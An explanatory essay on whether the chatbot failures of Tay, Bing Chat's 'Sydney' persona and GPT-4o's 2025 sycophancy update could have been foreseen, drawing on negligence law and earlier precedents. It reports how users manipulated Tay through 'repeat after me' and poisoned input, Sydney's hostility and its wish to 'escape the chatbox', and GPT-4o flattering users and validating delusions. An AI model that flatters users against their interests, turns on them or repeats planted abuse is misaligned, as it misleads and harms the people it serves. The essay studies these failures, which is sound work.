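# Chatbot failures that followed earlier warnings: Tay, Bing Chat and GPT-4o

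## The three failures, and what it means to call them foreseeable

Three times between 2016 and 2025, a large technology company released a chatbot to the public, or changed one already in public use, and then had to withdraw or restrict it within two weeks because of its replies. Microsoft built Tay and Bing Chat. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built the update to its GPT-4o model. Each case raises the question of whether the developer could have expected the failure, given what people had already said and what had already gone wrong elsewhere.

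Microsoft put Tay on Twitter and some other messaging services on 23 March 2016, as an experiment in casual conversation aimed at people aged 18 to 24. Users soon found it easy to steer into offensive remarks, according to the Inquirer's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online* (2016). Its posts included a denial of the Holocaust and offensive terms for a prominent female game developer (Ingram, 2016). Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*.

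Bing Chat was an addition to Microsoft's search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. The two companies presented it on 7 February 2023 (Mollman, 2023), and Microsoft opened it to a limited group of users. Some of them met a hostile or lovesick persona called "Sydney", Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. The best-known case is the two-hour chat that the New York Times columnist Roose (2023) described in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. The chatbot declared its love for him, claimed that his marriage was unhappy and said it wanted to "escape the chatbox" (Pringle, 2023, *‘I want to be alive 😈’*). Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had capped conversations at 5 turns a session and 50 a day, a turn being one question and one reply (Microsoft, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*).

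OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised virtually any idea uncritically, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported even outright delusions. This behaviour is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed ahead of every conversation). On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

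### How these systems learn, and how developers test them

Bing Chat and ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To produce a reply, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, starting from the conversation so far. The same model can therefore give polite answers in one chat and nasty ones in another. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* gives a partly similar explanation for Bing Chat, attributing some of the trouble to replies that mirrored the tone of the user's questions, mostly in sessions of 15 questions or more.

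Learning from users is a separate process, in which the developer lets what people say to a chatbot, or how they rate it, change its later replies. Tay's Twitter biography advertised that it would get "smarter" as more people talked to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s AI Twitter bot gets yanked offline after spouting racist, sexist tweets*. How much Tay learned is disputed. The computer scientist Kris Hammond told reporters that it had learned nothing and had probably just reflected what people typed, while Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots at another firm, called it a good example of machine learning. The Inquirer reported both views. On either account, strangers influenced what Tay said. Deliberately feeding a learning system bad examples to make it behave badly is called data poisoning.

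Users influenced GPT-4o through their ratings, which OpenAI used in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

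A toy example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × user approval. An honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, the honest reply has the higher reward, 0.80 to 0.66. If the weights are changed to 0.5 each, the flattering reply has the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intended it.

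Developers have several ways to catch such a problem before release. An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, before users see it, and scores the answers. An A/B test gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail. OpenAI does this for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. It also has experienced staff talk to each new model for a while to judge how it feels in use.

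All of these methods can miss faults. An offline evaluation can only catch a fault that somebody thought to write prompts for. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings will detect a fault if users dislike it, so it doesn't help much when the fault is flattery.

### Warnings and precedents

A warning is a statement, made before a release, that a certain kind of failure could or would occur. A precedent is an earlier failure of the same kind, whether or not anyone put its lesson into words. Confusing the two is unfair to developers, who may have had no way to learn of an earlier failure that the system's owner did not disclose.

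*Bot or Not?*, a game that Anthony Garvan made in 2014, is a very good precedent for Tay. Players chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a program, and the program learned from its earlier conversations. The game went wrong after it became popular on Reddit. But according to NDTV, Garvan told the story in a blog post on the Thursday that Tay was withdrawn, a day too late for it to serve as a warning.

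The same goes for much of the criticism that followed Tay. "I can't believe they didn't see this coming," Hammond said, and TechRadar thought that Microsoft should probably have guessed. They may well have been right, but they were judging a failure that had already happened. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was, affects experts too, so a warning counts only if it dates from before the release.

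### Foreseeable in kind, foreseeable in detail

A failure is foreseeable in kind if a developer could have expected the general type of failure, though not its wording, timing or trigger. It is foreseeable in detail if a developer could have expected the particular failure, including its trigger and form. Hardly any failures are foreseeable in detail. No one at Microsoft could have predicted that Bing Chat would generate a declaration of love for a newspaper columnist within ten days of its launch, but it is much easier to predict that a long conversation might turn hostile or disturbing.

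The distinction comes from the law of negligence, under which people claim damages for harm that someone else's carelessness caused. Judges set it out in two cases about fire. In *Wagon Mound*, named after the ship, careless engineers let a large quantity of oil overflow into the water, where it drifted to a wharf and caught fire (facts from the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*). The Privy Council rejected the wharf owners' negligence claim in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). The damage has to be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen, and nobody could reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

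The House of Lords decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate* two years later, in 1963. Post Office workmen had left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street, under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him terribly. No expert would have expected the explosion. The boy still won, because burns were the sort of injury to expect when children play with paraffin lamps. Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable".

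An obvious way to cheat with this rule is to choose the description that gives the answer one wants. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions*, written for law students, notes that the result depends on how widely or narrowly one describes the kind of damage. In *Hughes*, most of the Scottish judges who heard the case earlier treated an explosion as a separate kind of event and ruled against the boy. On appeal, Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding was too fine to accept.

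Whether a chatbot's failure was foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. "It will say something offensive" applies to nearly any chatbot, and a developer can do little with it. Nobody could have predicted Tay's exact posts. A useful warning falls between these extremes and names a mechanism: if a bot repeats what strangers tell it, some strangers will feed it slurs. Kowert (2017) gives a hypothetical example at this level, in which a company sells artificial intelligence software to a racist, who installs it in a robot butler and teaches it. The company can guess that some customer will teach the software something vile, even though it cannot know what this one will teach.

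A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), a boy was hurt while playing on a derelict boat that the council had left lying about. The House of Lords held the council liable even though the injury was not particularly likely. The council had saved nothing by leaving the boat there.

Lawyers still disagree about how far this carries over to artificial intelligence. Abungu (2026) grants that the unpredictability that helps these systems find novel solutions also means they may cause harm in ways no human explicitly foresaw. But *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* rejects the defence that a harm was unforeseeable merely because the route to it was new or obscure. The article concerns personal injury by autonomous systems, so it does not settle whether anyone was legally at fault over Tay's tweets. Its reasoning is still a good guide to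 what a developer can fairly plead. A developer that did not expect a particular sentence has a weak excuse unless it also had no reason to expect that sort of behaviour.

### What to ask of a warning

Even a genuine warning may have been too vague to use, or too late. Five questions sort this out:

1. How specific was it? A tester can do something with a named mechanism or trigger, and very little with a general worry.
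2. Was it public at the time? Some warnings stayed inside a company or between two companies, and came out only through later reporting. They count as evidence of what insiders knew. They are no evidence that outsiders could have known it.
3. Did it reach the people who decided on the release?
4. How long before the release did it come? A year leaves room for a redesign, whereas a day leaves only the choice between launching and waiting.
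5. What would acting on it have cost? Courts weigh this as well, and an American rule, the Hand formula, puts the weighing into algebra.

*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that on 23 November 2022 a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had produced the words "you are irrelevant and doomed" and similar abuse. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020, was a precursor of the new Bing. The outburst was therefore a precedent, and Gupta's complaint can also count as a warning, though only an implied one.

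Gupta's warning was specific. It quoted the replies at length, though Fortune could not confirm that they were authentic. It was also public, in that anyone could read it, but Ben Schmidt, of the information cartography firm Nomic, drew attention to it only in February 2023, after the launch. It came 76 days before the launch event, which was enough time to investigate but perhaps not to rebuild anything.

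It is much more doubtful that the warning reached anyone with a say in the release. Schmidt got the impression that the Microsoft representative who answered had no idea what was going on. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when Mollman asked, and had previously said only that it used insights from the earlier tests in its work on Bing.

When Microsoft introduced its cap, it wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, which suggests an earlier cap would have inconvenienced few of them. But Microsoft was relying on figures from live use, which it may not have had earlier, and the abuse Gupta received may have started before the fifth turn.

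### What to ask of a postmortem

A postmortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong, why, and what it will change. Companies write these accounts about themselves, often within days and under public pressure, so an admission in one deserves more trust than an excuse. Each postmortem can be read for what the developer claimed to have anticipated, what it claimed not to have anticipated, whom it held responsible, and what it promised to change.

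OpenAI admitted that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which comes close to conceding that this kind of failure was foreseeable. Microsoft wrote that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing Chat for social entertainment, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may have been right about the lab, but Gupta's complaint came from a trial with real users, so if it was authentic, Microsoft could have found the problem through that trial.

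The accounts differ most on responsibility. In its first statement on Tay, Microsoft pointed to a "coordinated effort by some users". OpenAI wrote that users' feedback mattered but that interpreting it correctly was OpenAI's own job.

The promises vary just as widely. Microsoft said in March 2016 that it was "making adjustments" to Tay, which committed it to nothing an outsider could check. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. Before the April release, its own testers had told it that the model felt slightly off, and it had launched anyway.

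## Tay, 2016: what was known about bots that learn from the public, and what Microsoft said afterwards

When Microsoft launched Tay, Jabberwacky, a chatbot that learned from the public, had been online since 1997, purely for entertainment. It added whatever users typed to a database and chose its replies by comparing the current conversation with old ones, without a script. In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, a paper from about 2005, De Angeli and Carpenter wrote that this made it "essentially a mirror of its audience". Because most visitors told the program they were human, it often claimed to be human too.

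Many visitors were abusive to the program. De Angeli and Carpenter selected 146 conversations from the log of 22 November 2004, including every one in which the user typed more than 20 times. They dropped ten that were mostly in other languages and sorted the most common words by meaning. About a tenth of these words were insulting or obscene. Fourteen conversations were mainly about hard-core sex, and these users continued for ten turns on average although the program had no material on the subject.

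*I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008) appeared in a journal in May 2008 with similar figures, and Times Higher Education reported the findings to a wider readership. De Angeli (2009) noted in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* that two other groups had found the same sort of abuse with other chatbots in 2008. So anyone who looked could have known, almost eight years before Tay, that many strangers will abuse a chatbot given the chance.

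These researchers did not predict that a chatbot would repeat the abuse to other people. De Angeli worried in 2009 that users who bullied a human-looking machine might become coarser, and that female-looking bots might reinforce stereotypes about women. She had little reason to worry about Jabberwacky's own language, because filtering had removed most of the bad manners and obscenities from it.

That filtering is the detail that matters most for Tay, because it shows that the best-known learning chatbot of its day needed cleaning, and a published paper recorded this some ten years before Microsoft's launch. De Angeli and Carpenter even suggested an experiment close to what Microsoft later did by accident. They proposed reversing the filter so that "both parties can aggress", because the resulting conversations would be interesting to study.

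### Watson, word lists and Coca-Cola

IBM had a similar experience in its laboratory with Watson, the computer system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson was poor at slang, so Eric Brown, the researcher in charge of it, tried to teach it the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions full of profanity. Watson could not tell the polite words from the rude ones, and in one test it answered a researcher's question with "bullshit". Brown's team of 35 built a swearing filter and removed the dictionary from Watson's memory. Lev-Ram (2013) reported this on 7 January 2013 in *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* and placed the attempt about two years earlier.

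The Watson story is a precedent for one part of Tay's failure. A system that absorbs public text will also absorb its vocabulary, even when nobody is attacking it. IBM's case involved no trolls and no audience, and IBM caught the fault in testing.

Hobbyists came nearest to giving a proper warning. On 12 September 2013 the bot-maker Darius Kazemi released a free list of words that his Twitter bots must never use. In *New npm package for bot-makers*, Kazemi (2013) wrote that a bot that draws on found text is in danger of posting something wildly inappropriate. He added that no filter would ever be perfect, but he did not want his bots to say anything he wouldn't say himself. His deliberately crude filter blocked any text that contained a listed word, even inside a longer one. In the notes to the software, Kazemi (2013) accepted that it would block "homogenous" and "Pakistan" because it would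 also catch new compound slurs. Kazemi and other bot-makers met in Boston later that year and spent much of the day discussing ethics and how to avoid offending people by accident.

Kazemi publicly named a mechanism, a platform and a remedy two and a half years before Tay, but he was thinking of accidents. His filter is meant to reduce accidental hate speech, as Veale (2024) points out in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, and it would let through a sentence that paired an ethnic group with an ordinary swear word. He did not discuss what happens when thousands of people deliberately supply the found text.

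In February 2015, pranksters tricked a Coca-Cola Twitter bot into posting fragments of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The bot was part of a campaign called #MakeItHappy and reposted other people's words in a cheerful form. This is the closest precedent for Tay, which came only thirteen months later. In both cases, strangers sent Nazi material to a famous company's Twitter bot, and the bot republished it. The one big difference is that Coca-Cola's bot only repeated what people sent and did not learn from it.

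Coca-Cola seems to have learned the lesson, but it then became too cautious. Its 2016 campaign let people put their own captions on animated pictures but blocked a long list of words. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and found that the banned words included "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco", according to Veale.

Twitter's problems with abuse were also publicly known. In 2015 its chief executive, Dick Costolo, admitted that the company was bad at dealing with abuse and trolls, according to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020).

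### Warnings from security research and from ethics

By 2016, security researchers had studied data poisoning for about a decade. They often studied attacks on spam filters, which learn from messages that outsiders send. In 2008 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a common spam filter, useless. The general lesson also applies to Tay, because whoever supplies the examples a system learns from has some control over the result. But the researchers were writing about attackers who wanted to get past a filter or break it, which is different from making a chatbot broadcast the attackers' messages.

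The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had also written about programs that change themselves through use. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) quotes two of their earlier papers. In 2008 they argued that everyone who designs, trains or deploys such a program shares responsibility for avoiding harm, and that not knowing how it will behave is no excuse. In 2011 they went further and wrote that the gains from self-modifying programs did not justify the "enormous risks", and that they preferred software to be "boringly predictable".

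Both papers predate Tay by years, but they are not very usable as warnings. The passages contain nothing about trolls or offensive language, and the 2011 advice amounts to almost never building a learning bot. Microsoft would never have accepted that advice, because it wanted to study how a bot could learn to converse.

### XiaoIce, the evidence on the other side

Microsoft had a much larger experiment of its own to learn from, and it had gone well. XiaoIce, a chatbot the company released in China in 2014, had become a companion to millions of young people. They turned to it after losing a job or when heartbroken, and often told it "I love you", according to a New York Times report quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

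How many millions is less clear. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, gave a figure of about 40 million people in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology he published on 25 March. Two days earlier, Fortune (2016) had reported 15 million on the social network Weibo. The two figures may measure different things. Rivas and colleagues give the larger figure as 40 million conversations, which looks like a mistake.

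Even at the lower figure, two years of live use by 15 million people is better evidence of how a chatbot behaves in public than a hobbyist's word list or an anecdote about Watson. A Microsoft engineer who had read everything described above might still have said that the company had tried this on an enormous scale and nothing terrible had happened.

XiaoIce's team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material and took care over Chinese taboos, according to Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*. If so, XiaoIce's good record was partly due to its screening, and it gave Microsoft reason to be confident about Tay only if Tay's screening worked as well in English and on American taboos.

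The setting was also different, since a bot that talks to one person at a time has no audience. In a round table published by Autostraddle, one bot-maker stressed how much a bot inside a website differs from one on a platform with many people, such as Twitter, where it can tag others and draw them in. XiaoIce was also on a social network, Weibo, so the contrast is imperfect. But the people in the New York Times report were confiding in a companion, and people have little fun corrupting a bot when nobody is watching.

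Lee's account further undermines the comparison. He presented Tay as a way to find out whether a bot like XiaoIce would captivate people in a radically different culture. That was a sensible research question, but it also means Microsoft knew it was changing the cultural setting, on which XiaoIce's safety might have depended.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay went live on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Microsoft had built it from anonymised public data and material by improvisational comedians, and had given it the manner of a young American woman. It could chat, tell jokes and caption users' photographs. It gained more than 50,000 followers within a day, according to Rivas and colleagues, and posted over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute.

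Microsoft had prepared responses for Tay on some sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* gives the example of the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014. Somebody at Microsoft had therefore considered which topics could embarrass the company, but the prepared responses did not cover Hitler.

Rivas and colleagues compiled a table of a few of Tay's early tweets and their times. At 8:32 in the evening of 23 March, Tay told a user that "humans are super cool". At 8:59 the next morning, it told two others that it hated everybody. At 11:41 it tweeted that feminists should burn in hell, and four minutes later that Hitler was right. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but their table shows that it took twelve and a half hours. Popular accounts of Tay often shorten the timeline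 in this way. The longer timeline reflects worse on Microsoft, because someone could have noticed during the night where things were heading.

At some point, staff began to edit and delete Tay's tweets, and some users objected under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. Microsoft then took the bot offline.

Microsoft's staff accidentally released Tay again for a short time on 30 March while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and it posted some tweets about drugs. It also got stuck repeating a line that told people they were too fast and should take a rest, which Rivas and colleagues say reached more than 200,000 feeds. Microsoft then made the account private. This second episode was an operating error rather than an attack, and it suggests that the team was careless in its testing five days after a public apology.

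### Repeating and learning

Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which posted whatever sentence a user typed after those words. According to Veale, the most damaging attacks began this way. Those tweets can be explained without machine learning, as can those of Coca-Cola's bot.

It is much harder to establish whether Tay also learned from what people fed it and then produced abuse for users who had not asked for it, though many writers have stated this as fact. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) said within days that Tay analysed and incorporated the language of tweets sent to it. Rivas and colleagues add, without evidence, that a phrase given after "repeat after me" entered Tay's vocabulary. Reason (2016) inferred from a developer's launch-day remark to BuzzFeed, "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets", that Tay must have drawn on racist remarks when it replied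 to other people.

The developer also said that Tay would get smarter in how it could speak "to you", in a more appropriate and relevant way. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that the experience would become more personalised for the individual user. Fortune reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. These statements describe a bot that remembers each person it talks to, so they don't show that one user's slurs would turn up in another user's conversation.

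Some evidence suggests that Tay's learning went beyond repeating what users dictated. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016) reported that the designers built Tay to use text from its interactions in both personal replies and general tweets. The article described this as a statistical process of recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words, not as learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay first parroted users and later generated racially charged conversations of its own. Some of the offensive tweets, such as the one about hating everybody, also do not read like dictation.

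Yet a bot can produce an original, offensive tweet that nobody taught it. Tay captioned a photograph of a Nazi leader "swag alert". That caption would have been harmless on nearly any other picture, so the simplest explanation is that the captioning function did not recognise the face. Hostile sentences could also have come from the public data Microsoft first trained Tay on, although Veale describes that data as carefully anodyne.

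In his apology, Lee wrote of "a vulnerability" without saying what it was, so the apology did not settle whether users had exploited one of Tay's functions or its training process. Microsoft had been slightly more informative in its first statement to the press, the day before. According to eWeek, it accused users of abusing Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like a function than a training process.

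Tay repeated abuse on command and probably reused some of what people wrote to it, but outsiders do not know how much of its worst material came from each. Both problems had precedents, and the answer affects which one Microsoft should have heeded. If users dictated most of the material, Tay's failure was almost the same as Coca-Cola's, and Microsoft could have avoided it by leaving out the repeat function. If Tay really absorbed its users' language, Jabberwacky is the better comparison, and Microsoft needed to filter what users wrote before Tay learned from it.

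### Peter Lee's apology

Lee's post is short and, for a corporate apology, frank. He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry", and Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, and most of the technology press repeated the phrase. Lee also makes several claims about foresight, which don't all support the same conclusion.

He begins with the preparations. He says the team had done a lot of filtering, carried out extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. All of this work, he adds, was meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which is a goal for a product that people use as intended. Testers can learn whether users enjoy a chat by recruiting people and asking them, but to learn what trolls will do, they need to behave like trolls themselves, preferably in a group.

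De Angeli and Carpenter had explained years earlier why such studies can be falsely reassuring. Most research on how people treat chatbots took place under controlled conditions, and people tend to behave better when they know they are being observed. Their own evidence came from Jabberwacky's records of conversations with anonymous visitors, who did not feel watched. They report that when De Angeli once asked a group to chat with a bot for a week and hand in their logs, the logs contained far less abuse than the Jabberwacky records. Microsoft's user studies, even if very thorough, may therefore have missed how people would treat Tay when they did not feel watched.

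Lee then writes that Microsoft had prepared for "many types of abuses" but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft expected people to try to abuse Tay, so by its own account this kind of failure was foreseeable. The word "oversight" suggests that the specific attack was foreseeable too, since it means missing something that could have been noticed.

Lee called the attack "coordinated" and said it came from "a subset of people". Reason doubted the coordination, saying that some of the people involved might have worked together but that no plot was necessary once people online had found out that Tay would repeat things. If the method was to type "repeat after me" and then something horrible, one person without technical skill could have done it. The doubt matters because a crowd of bored people copying one another is easier to foresee than a planned attack by a skilled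 group.

Microsoft then takes "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", the admission that critics quote most. This is a clear improvement on the previous day's statement, in which it blamed users. Read strictly, the admission could mean that Microsoft should have seen the possibility or merely that it regrets not seeing it. The word "oversight" makes the first reading more natural.

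Lee ends by qualifying all of this, writing that Microsoft cannot fully predict how people will misuse its systems "without learning from mistakes". This is true in general, and no sensible critic had asked for full prediction. But it is a weak defence of Tay, because a company can also learn from other companies' mistakes, and Coca-Cola had made a very similar one the year before, in front of the same public. It is unclear whether anyone on the Tay team knew about it. Lee does not mention Coca-Cola or any earlier bot except Microsoft's own, and Motherboard read his reference to XiaoIce as an attempt to explain how Microsoft had missed that Twitter is often a hub for abuse.

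### Bot-makers who called it predictable

On the day of Lee's apology, Motherboard published Sarah Jeong's article *How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist*, for which she had interviewed people who built Twitter bots as a hobby or an art. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016), which gives the article's date, quotes Kazemi telling Jeong that he took great care to make his bots seem "as inhuman and alien as possible", because nasty words hurt less when they clearly come from a machine. Microsoft had instead given Tay a young woman's face.

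Rob Dubbin, who ran a bot called Olivia Taters that also had a teenage persona, told Jeong that he used a filter but bad tweets kept getting past it by chance, so he deleted them by hand. The volume of Tay's tweets shocked him. In the part of the interview that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, he said it was surprising that anyone would let a bot tweet "ten thousand times an hour" and expect no regrets. The true average was nearer six thousand, but his point still holds.

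Parker Higgins had been even more cautious. He had planned a bot that would post lines from old popular songs, but scrapped the idea when he looked at the sheet music and found that much of it was extremely racist. Higgins (2016) notes in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard* that he had never told this story in public before, so Microsoft could not have learned from it. Everything else in Jeong's article also reached readers after Tay's failure. The interviews are still better evidence than ordinary hindsight, because the habits they describe were older than Tay. Kazemi's 2013 post proves this in his case, and Dubbin is unlikely to have started pruning his bot's tweets only that week.

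The interviewees differed on how easy the problem was. Higgins told Jeong that it is easy to stop a bot from using slurs, because "You just add one more line", according to Model View Culture. Dubbin's filter let things through all the time. They were probably talking about different things. A list of slurs would have blocked several of Tay's tweets, but not "Hitler was right", which contains no slur. To block tweets like that, someone has to think in advance of Hitler and every other name or event that could be used the same way.

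Within the week, MIT Technology Review listed four other remedies, none of them new in 2016: a list of banned terms, a limit on what Tay could learn from any single user, a rule keeping new material out of public tweets, and a human moderator. The limit on each user would have done little against a crowd. The rule about new material would have stopped Tay from spreading abuse it had learned. It would also have stopped users from dictating abusive tweets if it covered the "repeat after me" function.

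### The ethicists' case

Miller and colleagues made the most developed argument that Microsoft should have known. A conventional program stays the same after its release, so when it goes wrong its developers can usually trace the error to a piece of code. Learning software changes with every interaction, so nobody on the team understands it as well. They argue that a developer can therefore never be confident about how such a program will behave. In their view, Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular risk, but it should have expected Tay to behave in some way it had not foreseen.

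This argument is partly right, but it applies equally to XiaoIce, which also adapted to its users. By the same reasoning, Microsoft should have expected XiaoIce to go wrong in 2014, yet it ran for two years without any comparable scandal. Microsoft therefore could not have used the argument to work out which of the two bots to worry about. The paper also stretches its category by placing Tay beside Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. That was a dreadful failure, but the paper does not claim that hostile users caused it.

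Their practical complaints are stronger. They think Microsoft should have run the experiment with volunteers in a controlled setting, and they doubt a university's ethics board would have approved it as it stood. They also argue that staff should have checked Tay's tweets before the public saw them, at least for the first 24 hours. The attackers would then have had no audience and no way to tell whether they were succeeding.

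A rough calculation suggests that a company of Microsoft's size could have checked Tay's tweets by hand, though Dubbin thought hands-on care would be impossible at Tay's speed. If a moderator needs five seconds for a tweet, one person can check 720 an hour, and 6,000 an hour would take eight or nine people at a time. Peaks would have required more, and tired moderators make mistakes. Microsoft could also have slowed Tay down. The precaution would therefore have required a few dozen shifts, or a less lively bot, for the first day or two of an experiment. In the terms courts use for negligence, that is a small burden compared with a harm that was both likely and embarrassing.

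### The best reply to the critics

Alex Champandard, an artificial intelligence researcher who ran a Twitter bot that painted pictures, told Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that most bots that reply to people can be made to post incendiary things, and that the owner cannot control what happens. If that is true, Tay was an ordinary bot that attracted an extraordinary number of people who wanted to break it because it belonged to a large company. MIT Technology Review supports his view with a different argument. It listed four engineering fixes but said they would all have missed the root of the problem, because Tay did not understand what it was saying. A bot like that will eventually post something offensive that a list of banned words doesn't catch.

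A defender of Microsoft can add that nobody had combined these warnings. De Angeli and Brahnam knew about abusive users, Kazemi about found text, and the security researchers about poisoned training data, but before March 2016 none of them had written that trolls would teach a learning chatbot on Twitter to post Nazi slogans by its second day. Microsoft's own team was the only one that had run a social chatbot on a very large scale, and that chatbot had 40 million satisfied users. It takes hindsight to give more weight to a hobbyist's blog post from 2013.

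This is a good reply to the claim that the failure was foreseeable in detail, but a weaker one to the claim that this general kind of failure was foreseeable. Champandard's point supports the second claim, because if most reply bots can be turned this way, people who build them ought to know it. The closest precedent was also clear without being combined with other evidence. Coca-Cola's bot had shown that when a big brand republishes whatever strangers type, some of them will type passages from *Mein Kampf*, and Microsoft gave Tay a function that republished whatever users typed.

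The defence is stronger for the part of Tay's output that was learned, though it is unclear how large that part was. No public precedent showed how quickly a crowd could shift the bot's general language, so Microsoft would have had to guess. Jabberwacky had collected its conversations over years and had always had a filter.

### What Microsoft made of it later

In March 2016 Lee promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent". Apart from an accidental re-release five days later, Tay never returned. Rivas and colleagues, writing in 2020, found no sign of a proper re-release.

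Microsoft's account of Tay became more favorable over time. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, later called Tay a catalyst for the company, which suggests a broad change in how it worked, whereas Lee in 2016 had a specific vulnerability to repair and some general lessons to apply. Both could be right, since a narrow repair can lead to a wider rethink. But Scott was describing his own company in hindsight, and his claim should be checked against what Microsoft did with its next chatbots. Scott also said that no lab could have found Bing Chat's faults, which is much the same argument Lee had made about Tay seven years earlier.

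## Research and chatbot failures between Tay and Bing Chat

Scott's claim that no laboratory could have found Bing Chat's faults can be checked against the studies of misbehaving chatbots that several laboratories had published before the launch on 7 February 2023. The models in these studies, such as GPT-2 and Gopher, are long out of date, and their failure rates can't be used to judge today's chatbots, but the studies do show what a developer could have read at the time. Researchers already knew that chatbots could produce offensive and false text. It is less clear whether anyone had described a chatbot that became hostile to its user, made threats, declared its love or kept up a second persona.

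### The Tay effect, the ELIZA effect and the impostor effect

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) sorted the harm that chatbots do into three effects in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, a guide for researchers deciding whether to release a chatbot. Dinan worked at Facebook's AI research group. "E2E" stands for end-to-end, meaning the system learns to reply directly from examples of conversation, without hand-written rules.

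The instigator effect, or Tay effect, occurs when a system itself generates harmful content. The main example is Tay's tweet about feminists. Whether content is harmful can depend on the audience. For example, another chatbot, Alana, read out a news report that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which is a problem only if a child is listening.

The yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, occurs when a system agrees with something harmful that the user has said, or otherwise responds badly to it. ELIZA was Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which turned people's own phrases back on them without understanding them. "I agree with you!" becomes harmful when it follows a hateful statement, so a tester has to look at both sides of the exchange. In one example, researchers told Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, and it replied "Heck women:(".

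The impostor effect occurs when a system gives dangerous advice when safety is at stake. In a 2018 study, a volunteer playing someone on the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the volunteer took to mean they could drink until then. The researchers classified the potential harm as death.

These categories spread quickly. In March 2022, the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, from a US National Science Foundation workshop, repeated all three and again used Tay as the standard example of the first. People who tested chatbots professionally in 2022 had probably come across these categories.

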